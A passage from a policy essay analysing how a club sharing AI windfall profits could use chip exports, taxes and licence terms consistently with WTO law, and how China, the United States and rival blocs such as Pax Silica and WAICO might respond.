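Refusing to sell chips to outsiders would plainly conflict with Article XI. The model licence term probably would too, since a developer could not get a licence without signing. In 1988 a panel found that Japan's delays of up to three months in issuing licences had restricted chip exports. Later panels objected to licensing systems that gave officials open-ended discretion. A club could meet that objection by publishing fixed criteria and approving every developer that met them, but it would still be restricting exports. Jaffe notes that the United States could argue that Article XI covers only licences used to enforce quotas. No panel has settled that question for security controls.

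Article XI does not cover export taxes, so a WTO member could tax chip exports with less legal risk than blocking them. China gave up most export taxes when it joined the WTO, but Jaffe notes that most other members have made fewer such commitments. Taiwan or South Korea could therefore consider an export tax. The US Constitution forbids one on goods exported from American soil. An export tax could still violate Article I if developers that had signed the sharing commitments paid a lower rate.

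Although Article I uses the word "unconditionally", the WTO's Appellate Body said in a 2014 case about seal products that it bans only conditions that put like goods from some members at a disadvantage. If most of the developers that refused a sharing duty were Chinese, China could argue that the condition discriminated against goods bound for China, even if the duty applied to every developer in the world on the same terms.

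Article III matters for imports that contain an outsider's AI, such as robots. Two robots can be the same product even if only one maker shares its profits. Under a related rule, a country may charge imports the equivalent of an internal tax on like domestic products. *The CBAM Regulation and US BCA proposals* explains that lawyers still disagree about whether the EU's carbon charge is a border charge of this kind or an internal one. A windfall duty would fit even less well because it taxes a company's profits. Governments have long accepted border adjustments for taxes on products, such as sales taxes, but generally not for taxes on profits. A club would do better to collect from the developer through the tax system than to charge the imported robots at customs.

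### Rented compute and access to AI models

Renting out compute and giving access to a model running on the developer's computers are almost certainly services, but a downloaded model is harder to classify. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has an equal-treatment rule similar to Article I, with exemptions that members listed in advance. But members only have to open their markets to foreign suppliers, and treat them no worse than domestic ones, in the services they have listed in their schedules.

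Many members, including the EU and the United States, made commitments on computer services in the 1990s. A club could not safely assume that AI was too new to be covered. In a 2009 case about Chinese restrictions on publications and recordings, the Appellate Body read a commitment on distributing sound recordings as including electronic distribution. In 2005 it found that the United States had broken a commitment by banning online gambling from abroad, because a complete ban amounted to a quota of zero. A member that had made a commitment on the relevant service and then banned an outsider's AI could lose on the same grounds.

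Refusing to rent out compute seems less risky. GATS has no general ban on restricting exports of services, and it mainly protects foreign suppliers rather than foreign customers. A developer refused compute could still object if it also sold AI services in the refusing member's market, since the refusal might hurt it as a supplier. No panel appears to have decided such a case.

This advantage depends on how the club writes the law. If Japan told data centres in Japan which developers they could serve, it would be regulating a service. The American remote-access rule controls the chips sent to foreign data centres, so a club that copied it would be restricting exports of goods, and Article XI would apply.

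A charge on AI sales has another advantage under GATS, which lets a member treat foreign suppliers differently from its own in order to collect direct taxes, including taxes on profits, fairly or effectively. In the Windfall Clause example, the outsider would pay $52 billion on its sales to members, while a member's own developer with the same profits would owe $258 billion worldwide. The outsider could hardly claim to be worse off than its domestic competitor. This defence would be weaker if the club claimed all $258 billion from an outsider that made only a fifth of its sales to members.

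The tax exception does not justify treating some foreign countries better than others. The club should therefore give each developer credit for what it has shared, rather than exempt every company based in a friendly country.

### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

Until 2026, WTO members had also promised not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions. They first made this promise, known as the e-commerce moratorium, in 1998 and renewed it regularly, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). It expired on 30 March 2026, after ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to agree to extend it, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

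USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), from the office of the US trade representative, says Brazil and Turkey blocked an extension of the ban to the end of 2030. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* puts more of the responsibility on the United States, which at first wanted a permanent ban and would not settle for the roughly two years that Brazil offered. Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* reports that a coalition will go ahead with a separate e-commerce agreement that prohibits these duties among its members. Canada is among the signatories trying to bring it into force through interim arrangements, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*.

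The end of the moratorium gives an AI club only limited help. Down To Earth lists cloud services among the things the moratorium covered, so a WTO member outside the new agreement now has more freedom to put a customs duty on AI sold from abroad. But that duty would fall only on foreign AI, which could break a commitment to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones. A charge through the tax system is the better design, and the moratorium never prevented one because such a charge is not a customs duty.

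### When access may depend on another country's policy

A measure that breaks these rules can still be legal under one of the general exceptions in Article XX of GATT and Article XIV of GATS. The most useful case for a club is *US–Shrimp*, in which India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged a US ban on shrimp from countries that did not require their trawlers to use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets.

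In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that a country could make market access depend on exporters adopting a policy it had chosen. The ban also served one of the listed aims, conserving exhaustible natural resources, because the turtles were endangered and some migrated through American waters. The United States lost because of how it applied the ban:

- It expected other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their conditions.
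- It turned away shrimp from boats that used the devices if their government lacked certification.
- It negotiated seriously with some countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained.
- It gave some countries three years to adapt and others four months.
- It gave countries that it refused no proper hearing or written reasons.

The United States then accepted programmes of comparable effectiveness and tried to negotiate a treaty with the Asian countries. Malaysia complained again, but in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised system, even though the negotiations had not yet produced an agreement.

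An AI club could follow the same approach by accepting different ways of sharing that are worth about the same. It should also credit a developer that shares voluntarily, even if its home government has no law requiring it. The jurisdictional certificates that Trager and colleagues propose would need to change, because they would punish such a developer for its government's refusal.

Magnaghi adds that treating countries alike can count as discrimination when their circumstances differ, and thinks the EU's carbon charge is legally vulnerable because it makes little allowance for poorer countries. A windfall threshold avoids much of this problem, since few companies from poor countries will earn as much as 0.1% of world output.

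### Is sharing one of the permitted aims?

Neither list of exceptions mentions redistribution, which is the harder problem. Turtles fit easily under the exception for natural resources, but AI profits do not. A club could spend the revenue from the duty on vaccines and argue that the duty protects health, but by that reasoning almost any tax could qualify.

GATT has an exception for measures essential to distributing goods in short supply, provided the measures respect all members' entitlement to an equitable share of the world's supply. During a chip shortage, a club that required developers to pass some chips on to poorer countries might be able to defend the requirement under this exception. The exception would not cover a duty to pay money, and GATS has no equivalent.

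The remaining exception is for public morals. In 2017 a panel accepted that Brazil's aims of closing the digital divide and promoting social inclusion fell within it. Brazil still lost, because its tax breaks for makers of digital television equipment were not necessary for those aims. This is probably the best precedent for a sharing club, although Brazil was concerned with inclusion at home. The 2014 seal case helps with aims that extend beyond a country's borders, because the Appellate Body accepted the EU's moral concern about the welfare of seals, many of them killed outside the EU.

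The latest ruling, from January 2026, is less encouraging. A panel rejected an American public-morals defence of clean-energy tax credits that favoured domestic materials. Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, explains that the panel allowed for moral norms with economic aspects but not for concerns that were only about economics or security. The United States showed that theft and forced labour offended its public morals, but failed to show the same for the wider Chinese conduct it called unfair, because US law did not prohibit all of that conduct. The panel also noted that the United States was itself using subsidies and government intervention to dominate certain industries.

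A club would therefore have to impose the duty on its own developers first, and say in the law that keeping an enormous windfall from AI is wrong. It would also have to send the money abroad, because members that spent it on their own AI industries would look much like the United States did in that case. Magnaghi mentions a 2023 American carbon bill that would have paid most of its border charge into the United Nations' Green Climate Fund. A panel might find that kind of commitment more convincing than a general promise to do good.

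Even then, the club would have to show that the condition was necessary. An outsider could suggest that members give away more of their own money instead, which would help the same people without restricting trade. The club's best reply is that it objects morally to a few firms keeping the gains, which donations by others would not address. I am not confident that this argument would succeed, because no panel has accepted a moral duty to redistribute profits between countries.

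### Can a duty to share money count as security?

The security exception in GATT's Article XXI allows a member, in certain circumstances, to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The main circumstances are trade in arms or military supplies, and "war or other emergency in international relations". GATS has a similar exception.

For decades, governments hardly tested the security exception. When Czechoslovakia challenged American export controls in 1949, it lost by 17 votes to 1, and the other governments never examined its claim of unequal treatment in detail. The first panel ruling on the exception came in 2019, in *Russia–Traffic in Transit*. Ukraine had complained about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Russia said the panel had no power to review a security decision.

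The panel disagreed. It held that a state largely decides for itself what its security requires, if it acts in good faith, but that a panel decides whether a war or emergency exists. It found that one existed between Russia and Ukraine, so Russia won.

Later respondents did less well. In 2020 a panel found no plausible connection between Saudi Arabia's security and its failure to prosecute the large-scale piracy of a Qatari broadcaster's programmes. In December 2022 panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium and an American labelling requirement for goods from Hong Kong, finding that the United States had not shown an emergency in either case. The Hong Kong panel said an emergency had to be of "the utmost gravity" and involve a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations between states.

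A developer that keeps its profits comes nowhere near this, and its refusal to share doesn't turn its chips into military supplies. A club would also undermine its argument by selling the same chips to the same developer as soon as the developer signed. A safety club could make a much better case for denying chips to a state developing dangerous AI. But if it added a sharing duty, it would still need a separate defence for denying chips to a state that was safe but would not share.

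Article XXI also covers action under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace and security. A Security Council resolution might therefore help, but either the United States or China could veto it.

### Russia's case against the carbon charge

A WTO panel is now examining the EU's carbon border charge. Russia asked for talks in May 2025, but the EU declined. The EU then objected to Russia's first request for a panel, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026). A second request succeeds automatically, and dpa-AFX's *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln* (2026) reports that the WTO set up the panel on 25 September.

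Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia brings WTO claims against CBAM and other countries express serious concerns* reports that Russia accuses the EU of, among other things, discriminating by origin, giving too little weight to other countries' climate policies and relying on its own default values for emissions. An AI club could face similar complaints if it assumed a large windfall for secretive developers or gave credit only for payments into a fund.

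The EU will take part in the case and is confident that the scheme is legal, but it will deal only with the panel, not with Russia, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026). The EU has also said that it has in effect suspended its WTO obligations to Russia to protect its security because of the war in Ukraine. If the panel decided the case on that basis, the ruling might give a sharing club very little guidance on charges with credits. An EU victory on the climate exception would only partly help the club, which would still need a listed aim of its own.

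### China's complaint over chips

China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022 and has since expanded the complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. It relies on Articles I and XI, among others, and argues that the United States is using security to protect its technological lead. The United States agreed to talks but maintained that the WTO cannot review security decisions. The case had not reached a panel when Jaffe wrote about it in 2026.

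Jaffe considers the legality of the controls a surprisingly close question. After the 2022 rulings, the United States would probably struggle to prove an emergency. It would have a better chance with the provision on military supplies because the Chinese military has reportedly obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls, but a sharing club would have no such evidence.

China has had more success outside the WTO. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have high-tech and military uses. The following year, the United States suspended a rule extending export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, and in exchange China loosened its controls on minerals. A country outside a club might likewise retaliate long before a WTO panel ruled on the club's access condition.

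### What is a ruling worth without an appeals body?

The WTO's Appellate Body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, but nobody can hear the appeal, so the ruling does not become binding and the winner gets no WTO authorisation to retaliate.

The United States appealed the tax-credit ruling in February, according to Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*. Bahamas Trade Info's *EU appeals dispute panel report regarding duties on imports of biodiesel* (2025) reports that the EU also appealed a ruling, in a case that Indonesia had brought. But losing governments do not always appeal. Freight News' *WTO members adopt panel report regarding EU duties on fatty acids* describes another case with Indonesia in which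 the EU let the ruling become binding. In a third case, over palm oil, Indonesia has asked for permission to retaliate because it says the EU has not complied, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the special DSB meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026).

The EU, China, Japan and Britain are among the WTO members that have agreed to use an interim appeal system with one another, but the United States has not joined. A sharing club led by the EU would therefore be more vulnerable to a complaint from China than to one from the United States, because the EU could not block a Chinese victory by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. The United States might bypass the WTO altogether, since it can investigate and retaliate under Section 301 of its own trade law.

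A club that lost a WTO case would still have time to collect money, because cases can take years and members normally get a further period to comply. The WTO does not usually order refunds. If the club kept imposing the charge after that, arbitrators would limit retaliation to the harm the charge caused. They usually measure harm as lost trade, which might be small for a charge on profits that left prices and sales unchanged. But in a 2004 dispute over an old American anti-dumping law, arbitrators allowed the EU to count what its companies had to pay under that law. Under that approach, the limit in the AI example could be $52 billion a year.

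### Refusal, charge or licence term

The designs below run roughly from highest to lowest legal risk. The order is a judgement, since no panel has ruled on any of them.

| Design | Main legal problem | Best argument for the club | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing chips | Article XI bans export restrictions | Security, which fits badly | Very high |
| Refusing to let an outsider sell AI | A ban can count as a quota of zero | Public morals | High |
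| Requiring developers to accept a chip licence term | It still restricts exports | Public morals, with fixed criteria and credit for similar duties | High |
| Taxing chip exports | Signatories would pay a lower rate | Article XI allows export taxes | Moderate |
| Refusing to rent out compute at home | The developer may also be a protected supplier | GATS has no general ban on export restrictions | Moderate |
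| Charging for AI sales | Outsiders from different countries may pay different amounts | Members' own developers pay the same duty, and credit follows actual payments | Fairly low |
| Agreeing a licence term with the outsider's government | Other countries may demand the same terms | The government that could complain has consented | Lowest |

A negotiated licence term is the safest option only if the outsider's government takes part. WTO rights belong to governments, so even if a Chinese developer accepted the term in return for chips, China could still challenge it. A government that had accepted the term would have little reason to bring a case, but by then the club would already have persuaded the holdout. If the government still refuses, a charge on AI sales is safer.

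Members could not rely on the exception for free trade areas, because an agreement limited to AI would be too narrow. GATT lets countries favour one another in such an area only if they remove barriers to substantially all their trade in goods, and GATS requires similarly broad coverage of services.

Countries that restrict trade to enforce AI sharing commitments could ask the rest of the WTO for a waiver. In 2003 members granted one for the Kimberley Process, whose participants agree not to trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. An AI sharing club that refused trade with outsiders would work in much the same way, but stopping the sale of diamonds that fund wars was an easier cause to support than taxing the most profitable companies in the world. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of the members, but in practice they decide by consensus, so the United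 States or China could probably block it.

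## Could it reach a government's own AI programme?

A club's trade rules and contracts work best on companies that want its customers, chips or rented compute. But the outsider could also be a government that runs or directs its own AI development. Such a state programme may not need any of these things, or may already have them.

### What changes when the developer is a government

A border charge raises nothing from a programme with no foreign customers, because m, the fraction of sales that go to members, is zero in the formula m · (D − C). The duty D would probably be zero too, because the Windfall Clause bases it on profits, and an AI system that designs missiles doesn't earn any. The club would need to base the duty on something else, such as compute used or national income, and a secretive government could hide how much compute it used.

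Courts are less useful as well. Many countries let people sue a foreign state over its commercial dealings but not over acts of government, and they usually protect its military property from seizure. A club could ask the government to waive its immunity in advance. Argentina waived its immunity for bonds it later defaulted on in 2001. Some creditors won judgments in New York, and in 2012 they persuaded a court in Ghana to hold an Argentine naval ship, but an international tribunal ordered its release. Argentina settled in 2016. By then an American court had barred it from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid these creditors, and a new government wanted to borrow abroad again.

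Governments also want to win for reasons other than money. Write W for what the security advantage of winning is worth to a government, and K for the security cost of accepting the duty, such as admitting auditors. The largest share it would accept becomes

s = (1 − p_out/p_in) · (1 + W/V) + (M − K)/(p_in · V)

Suppose refusing cuts a government's chance of winning only from 0.20 to 0.18, V is $10 trillion and it has no trading profit. If it cared only about money, the limit would be 10%. If W is $40 trillion, the limit rises to 50% before counting K, the cost of opening a secret programme. Caring about security therefore makes a government willing to share more in return for chips it really needs. But a K of $1 trillion would reduce the limit to zero, and a government that thought its survival depended on AI might well put K higher than that.

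Of the three levers, only chip supply is likely to affect a secret programme directly. A government would be unlikely to run such work on cloud servers that a foreign company could switch off. The club could penalise the country's other exports, as in Nordhaus's climate club, but that would break more trade promises and hurt firms with no connection to AI.

### How long could China manage without new chips?

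China has no publicly known government project to build a frontier model, and its leading developers are companies. But the state pays for some of the hardware they depend on. According to the blog AI Central, the state's third national chip fund, launched in May 2024, totals $47.5 billion and invests in the chipmaker SMIC and in equipment makers.

High-bandwidth memory is the main shortage. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. About 430,000 of them rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the domestic supply of memory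 in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. The Council on Foreign Relations also expected about 4% for 2026, although it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

Chips already in data centres last much longer than a stockpile of parts. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found 9% of the company's chips failing each year. At that rate, about two-thirds would still work after four years. Goedecke gives examples of chips lasting longer, including Google processors still running after eight years. Old chips usually become uncompetitive before they all break. Across five recent chip designs, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between release and last use for one of the ten largest training runs.

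ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million H100s, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. It rents about 1.0 million of these abroad. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table shows China's share if it got no new chips, even from its own factories, and everyone else's stock grew at that rate.

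| Years after the cut-off | China keeps its rented compute | China loses it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 9% |
| 1 | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.6% |

The real decline would be slower, because China would keep making chips and smuggling in others. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

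A shortage would also affect a state programme last. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes a Chinese developer saying that daily demand took up the vast majority of available compute. Companies have to keep serving their customers, but a government can take the chips they use to do so. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of their rated speed, these could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, nearly three times the reporting threshold in the 2023 American executive order. Huawei's less mature software would probably reduce that, and the site has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Still, a cut-off seems more likely to delay a project with first claim on the country's chips than to stop it.

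The club would then have to use the delay to get a promise to share. China already can't buy the best chips freely, so the club would mostly be offering to restore access rather than threatening to remove it. Its members restrict chip sales partly because they fear helping China's military, and a programme run by the Chinese state is the customer they would least want to supply. They might be more willing to rent China compute for civilian research in a data centre they could monitor.

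China could also restrict its exports. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that American electronics already depend on China's circuit boards and may soon depend on its simpler chips. But China has more to lose from a general breakdown in trade. Epoch AI estimates China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

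### When the outsider is the United States

The American case is very different. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, and finds that five American companies owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025. Other countries therefore have little compute that they could refuse to rent to it.

American companies need products from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Besides lithography machines and memory, Brookings lists optics, measuring equipment, wafers and other materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that Taiwan's chip industry also does packaging and testing, and has more than 300 companies across the whole production chain.

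If Taiwan stopped shipping processors or South Korea stopped shipping memory, the growth of American data centres would slow sharply once stocks ran out. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, the effect would take much longer, because existing factories would carry on, and TSMC would suffer before any American AI developer did. Even a complete halt would leave the United States with most of the world's AI compute. China could not catch up for years using its own chips, so the threat would be fairly weak unless the allies were also willing to supply China.

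Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks American companies are the likely developers of superintelligence. He proposes that middle powers insist on the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces. If the United States refused, the middle powers would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. Davidson concedes that this is a long way from anything governments would currently consider. Late in the race, the middle powers might also demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

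Davidson's premise that the United States needs its allies has some support. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that only a coalition can match China's protected home market and production capacity. It is also technically possible for allies to supply China instead. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip that found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. But Taiwan has the strongest position and is the least free to use it, because it relies on American support against China, which claims its territory.

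Brookings argues that middle powers should not use these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It expects the United States to react even to a modest joint effort to build independent capacity. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences and cloud contracts, use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part, or impose tariffs on semiconductors. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could easily hurt it.

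The United States may object to a sharing club before the club has threatened anyone. Japan, South Korea and the EU have signed Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter saying that countries cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Nobody has established whether the department sent the letter, but a club that put conditions on chip supply would seem to be such an initiative.

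Brookings has the better argument about a sharing duty. Davidson wants governments to demand AI that their armed forces need, and a government might risk a confrontation to get that. The Netherlands would not risk one for the $560 million a year it would receive in the earlier worldwide split. The United States would not believe its allies if they threatened to supply China with chips over its refusal to pay into a fund for poor countries.

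However, Davidson's proposal might spread the gains in another way. AI companies may capture only a small part of the value their systems create, with much of the rest going to those with factories, skilled workers and trusted brands, most of them outside the United States. If so, a country that has these things could gain more from access on equal terms than from a share of the developers' profits, though a country that lacks them would still want the money.

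Any leverage will probably shrink. Davidson expects this to happen as the United States pulls ahead, and the American government is also investing in substitutes. *The US Government Is Now a Shareholder in 26 Companies* (Moe On Margin, 2026) lists stakes in the chipmaker Intel and in xLight, a start-up whose laser system the newsletter presents as a challenge to ASML.

### When a bound firm builds AI for its government

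Private firms still do most American AI development, so a sharing duty on firms would cover most of it. The main federal programme, the Genesis Mission, uses AI to speed up scientific research. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and by July 2026 its partners had committed more than $800 million, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026.

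Genesis depends heavily on such companies. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia among the collaborators. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the approach as "let's make a business deal that works for industry and government" (GovCIO Media, 2026).

Under the Windfall Clause, a firm's duty depends on its profits rather than its technology. If a developer sold the Pentagon a model for $20 billion and made $5 billion on the deal, only the $5 billion would count, even if the model saved the government $500 billion. The club could also require any recipient of the model to accept the duty. But a contract between a fund and a company cannot bind the company's government, which could pass a law ordering the company to hand over the model.

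A fund could count a developer's profits from classified work without learning what it had built, since American defence contractors already publish audited accounts that include secret work. Disputes would be harder to resolve. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a case about a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court decided that judges could not rule on the contractors' defence without exposing state secrets, and left both sides where they had been before the lawsuit. A fund claiming an unpaid share of a secret contract might likewise get nothing.

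Full nationalisation could end the payments. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Suppose a trust holds 10% of a developer's shares, as in the model licence term, and the government takes over the company when it is worth $1 trillion. The trust might receive a one-off $100 billion, but the company could later earn the windfall on which it would have owed $258 billion a year had it stayed private.

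A partial takeover would weaken the trust's position too. Under the Senate bill, for example, the trust's stake would fall from 10% to 5%. American courts would have to follow such an act of Congress even if it overrode the licence term's rule against dilution.

American proposals range from small government stakes in AI companies to complete control. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes a suggestion by OpenAI's Sam Altman that leading AI companies each give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the government to take them over, while R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and ownership. A 5% stake would leave a firm's duty in place but give the government a reason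 to resist that duty. In the Windfall Clause example, the government's 5% of the $258 billion would be worth about $13 billion a year.

A club would still have some leverage over a nationalised company that sold AI abroad, because it could charge the company's customers. In England, a state-owned company that is legally separate from the government can claim immunity only for acts of sovereign authority, which do not include ordinary sales.

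A promise to share access to models is less reliable than a promise to share money, because a government can block access within hours, as the June 2026 directive to Anthropic did. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls that order an escalation in the use of export controls. A sharing contract should require the developer to pay money instead if its government blocks access. The government could block those payments too, but it would be harder to justify that as a way to control dangerous technology.

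### What might persuade a government to accept?

Two rival governments could insure each other by agreeing, before either has won, that the winner will give the loser part of its windfall. Suppose each pledges 10% of a $10 trillion windfall and one has a 60% chance of winning. On average, that government would pay $600 billion and receive $400 billion, so it would sign only if a dollar were worth at least 1.5 times as much to it after losing as after winning.

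Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. On that assumption, if winning would raise a country's income by a third, the country would favour a small mutual pledge to share the gains only if its chance of winning were below about 57%. If winning would make it ten times richer, the limit would be about 91%. Mutual insurance therefore becomes more attractive as the possible windfall grows, while the threat of lost trade matters less. The loser would still need some way to make the winner pay.

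The club might secure regular contributions from the United States by guaranteeing it memory, chipmaking equipment and spare parts for 20 years. Chatham House recommends a similar exchange, in which middle powers trade specialised capabilities for guaranteed access to advanced models or compute. Brookings would presumably find such an offer less provocative than a threat, although the United States could ask why it should make contributions to get goods it already buys.

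A government might accept more if it shared control of the programme. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI through a public-private partnership, with access to advanced chips as a major incentive to join. The partners could agree on how to share the gains before building anything. If the allies also held shares in the project and hosted some of its data centres, the United States would find it harder to keep everything for itself. But the United States would have to give up some of its lead to get the allies' help, which it may not think it needs.

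A winner would also want other countries to tolerate its position. Davidson suggests that if the United States bound itself not to attack them, they might cooperate economically and leave its data centres alone. A promise to share could be part of the same settlement, because countries that expected to benefit would have less reason to sabotage the programme.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent. It recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and in return they promised to negotiate towards disarmament and help other members with peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty does not specify how much help they must give. Powerful governments may accept a duty to share in exchange for recognition, but they will probably try to keep that duty just as vague.

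## What happens when a rival bloc offers other terms?

A country or developer that dislikes a club's terms may be able to get chips, models or investment elsewhere. Over the past year, the United States and China have each gathered a group of countries around AI. Neither group is a sharing club, but a sharing club would have to recruit from the same countries.

### Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation

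Pax Silica is the American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. According to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), it began in December 2025 with the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. The EU signed the declaration in June to secure supply chains and create new business for European companies, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

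China's group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) dates its founding agreement to 16 July. According to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), the founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

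| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Latest membership count | 25, in October 2026 | 38, in November 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, which China ratified on 6 November |
| What members do | Pursue joint projects and coordinate export controls | Cooperate on training, research, technical standards and open-source AI |
| What members get | Access to shared investment opportunities | Help with AI skills, and easier access to AI technology and services |
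| Duty to share profits | None | None |

The October figure comes from RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, and the November figure comes from China's foreign ministry, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). China was the first country to ratify the WAICO agreement, and its officials are still working to get the organisation running. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) covers the ratification vote.

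WAICO asks very little of its members. A state television report carried in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) describes it as a platform for exchange and says that joining does not affect a country's cooperation with anyone else or put unnecessary limits on its AI development. WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries build their own AI capacity so that they benefit equally. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) adds common technical standards and support for open-source software to the organization's aims.

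This is closer to the language of sharing than anything in Pax Silica. China's foreign ministry talks about letting every country share the dividends of AI. But WAICO does not appear to have a contribution rate or a fund, and China could meet its promises with a few training courses.

Signatories of the American AI Opportunity Statement commit to favoring pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). A government that signed it and then joined a sharing club could expect Washington to complain that a duty on AI profits is anti-growth.

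Membership of Pax Silica does not guarantee chips. Singapore helped found the group, yet since November exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips there. The same rule covers Brazil and Indonesia, which helped found WAICO. A sharing club could therefore offer signatories a firm promise of supply, which neither group provides.

### The draft letter to 35 countries

In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft, which does not name China, urges them to choose between the American initiative and conflicting ones. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes American officials as writing, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The officials also called the Pax Silica declaration a commitment rather than a subscription, although it is non-binding.

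No public evidence shows that the department sent the letter. The draft was undated, and the department refused to comment on it. By 21 August the department had not publicly adopted the position, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

Kazakhstan is the only state known to belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in June and the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and RUSI still counted it in both groups on 22 October.

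Kazakhstan depends heavily on American hardware. RUSI reports that both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and that the first was late because of the wait for an export licence. Kazakhstan is also building a $10 billion data centre complex for 100,000 Nvidia chips. But the United States also relies on Kazakhstan, which mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of what American reactor operators received, according to The Times of Central Asia. If Washington made Kazakhstan choose between blocs, it would probably keep the chips, but the uranium supply gives Washington a reason not to force that choice.

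The leak might have discouraged others from joining WAICO. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the organisation grew from 29 members to 38 in its first month. The foreign ministry's figure was still 38 almost three months later. But the countries most eager to join may have signed first, and the ministry was counting only founding members.

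Demanding exclusivity would be a mistake for a sharing club. The club needs developers that might earn a windfall to promise to share it, and Kazakhstan isn't one of them. If the club required Kazakhstan to leave WAICO, it would lose a possible member without bringing any developer closer to signing.

### Could China supply the chips?

Huawei's chips are improving, but China makes too few of them to meet demand at home, let alone supply many other countries.

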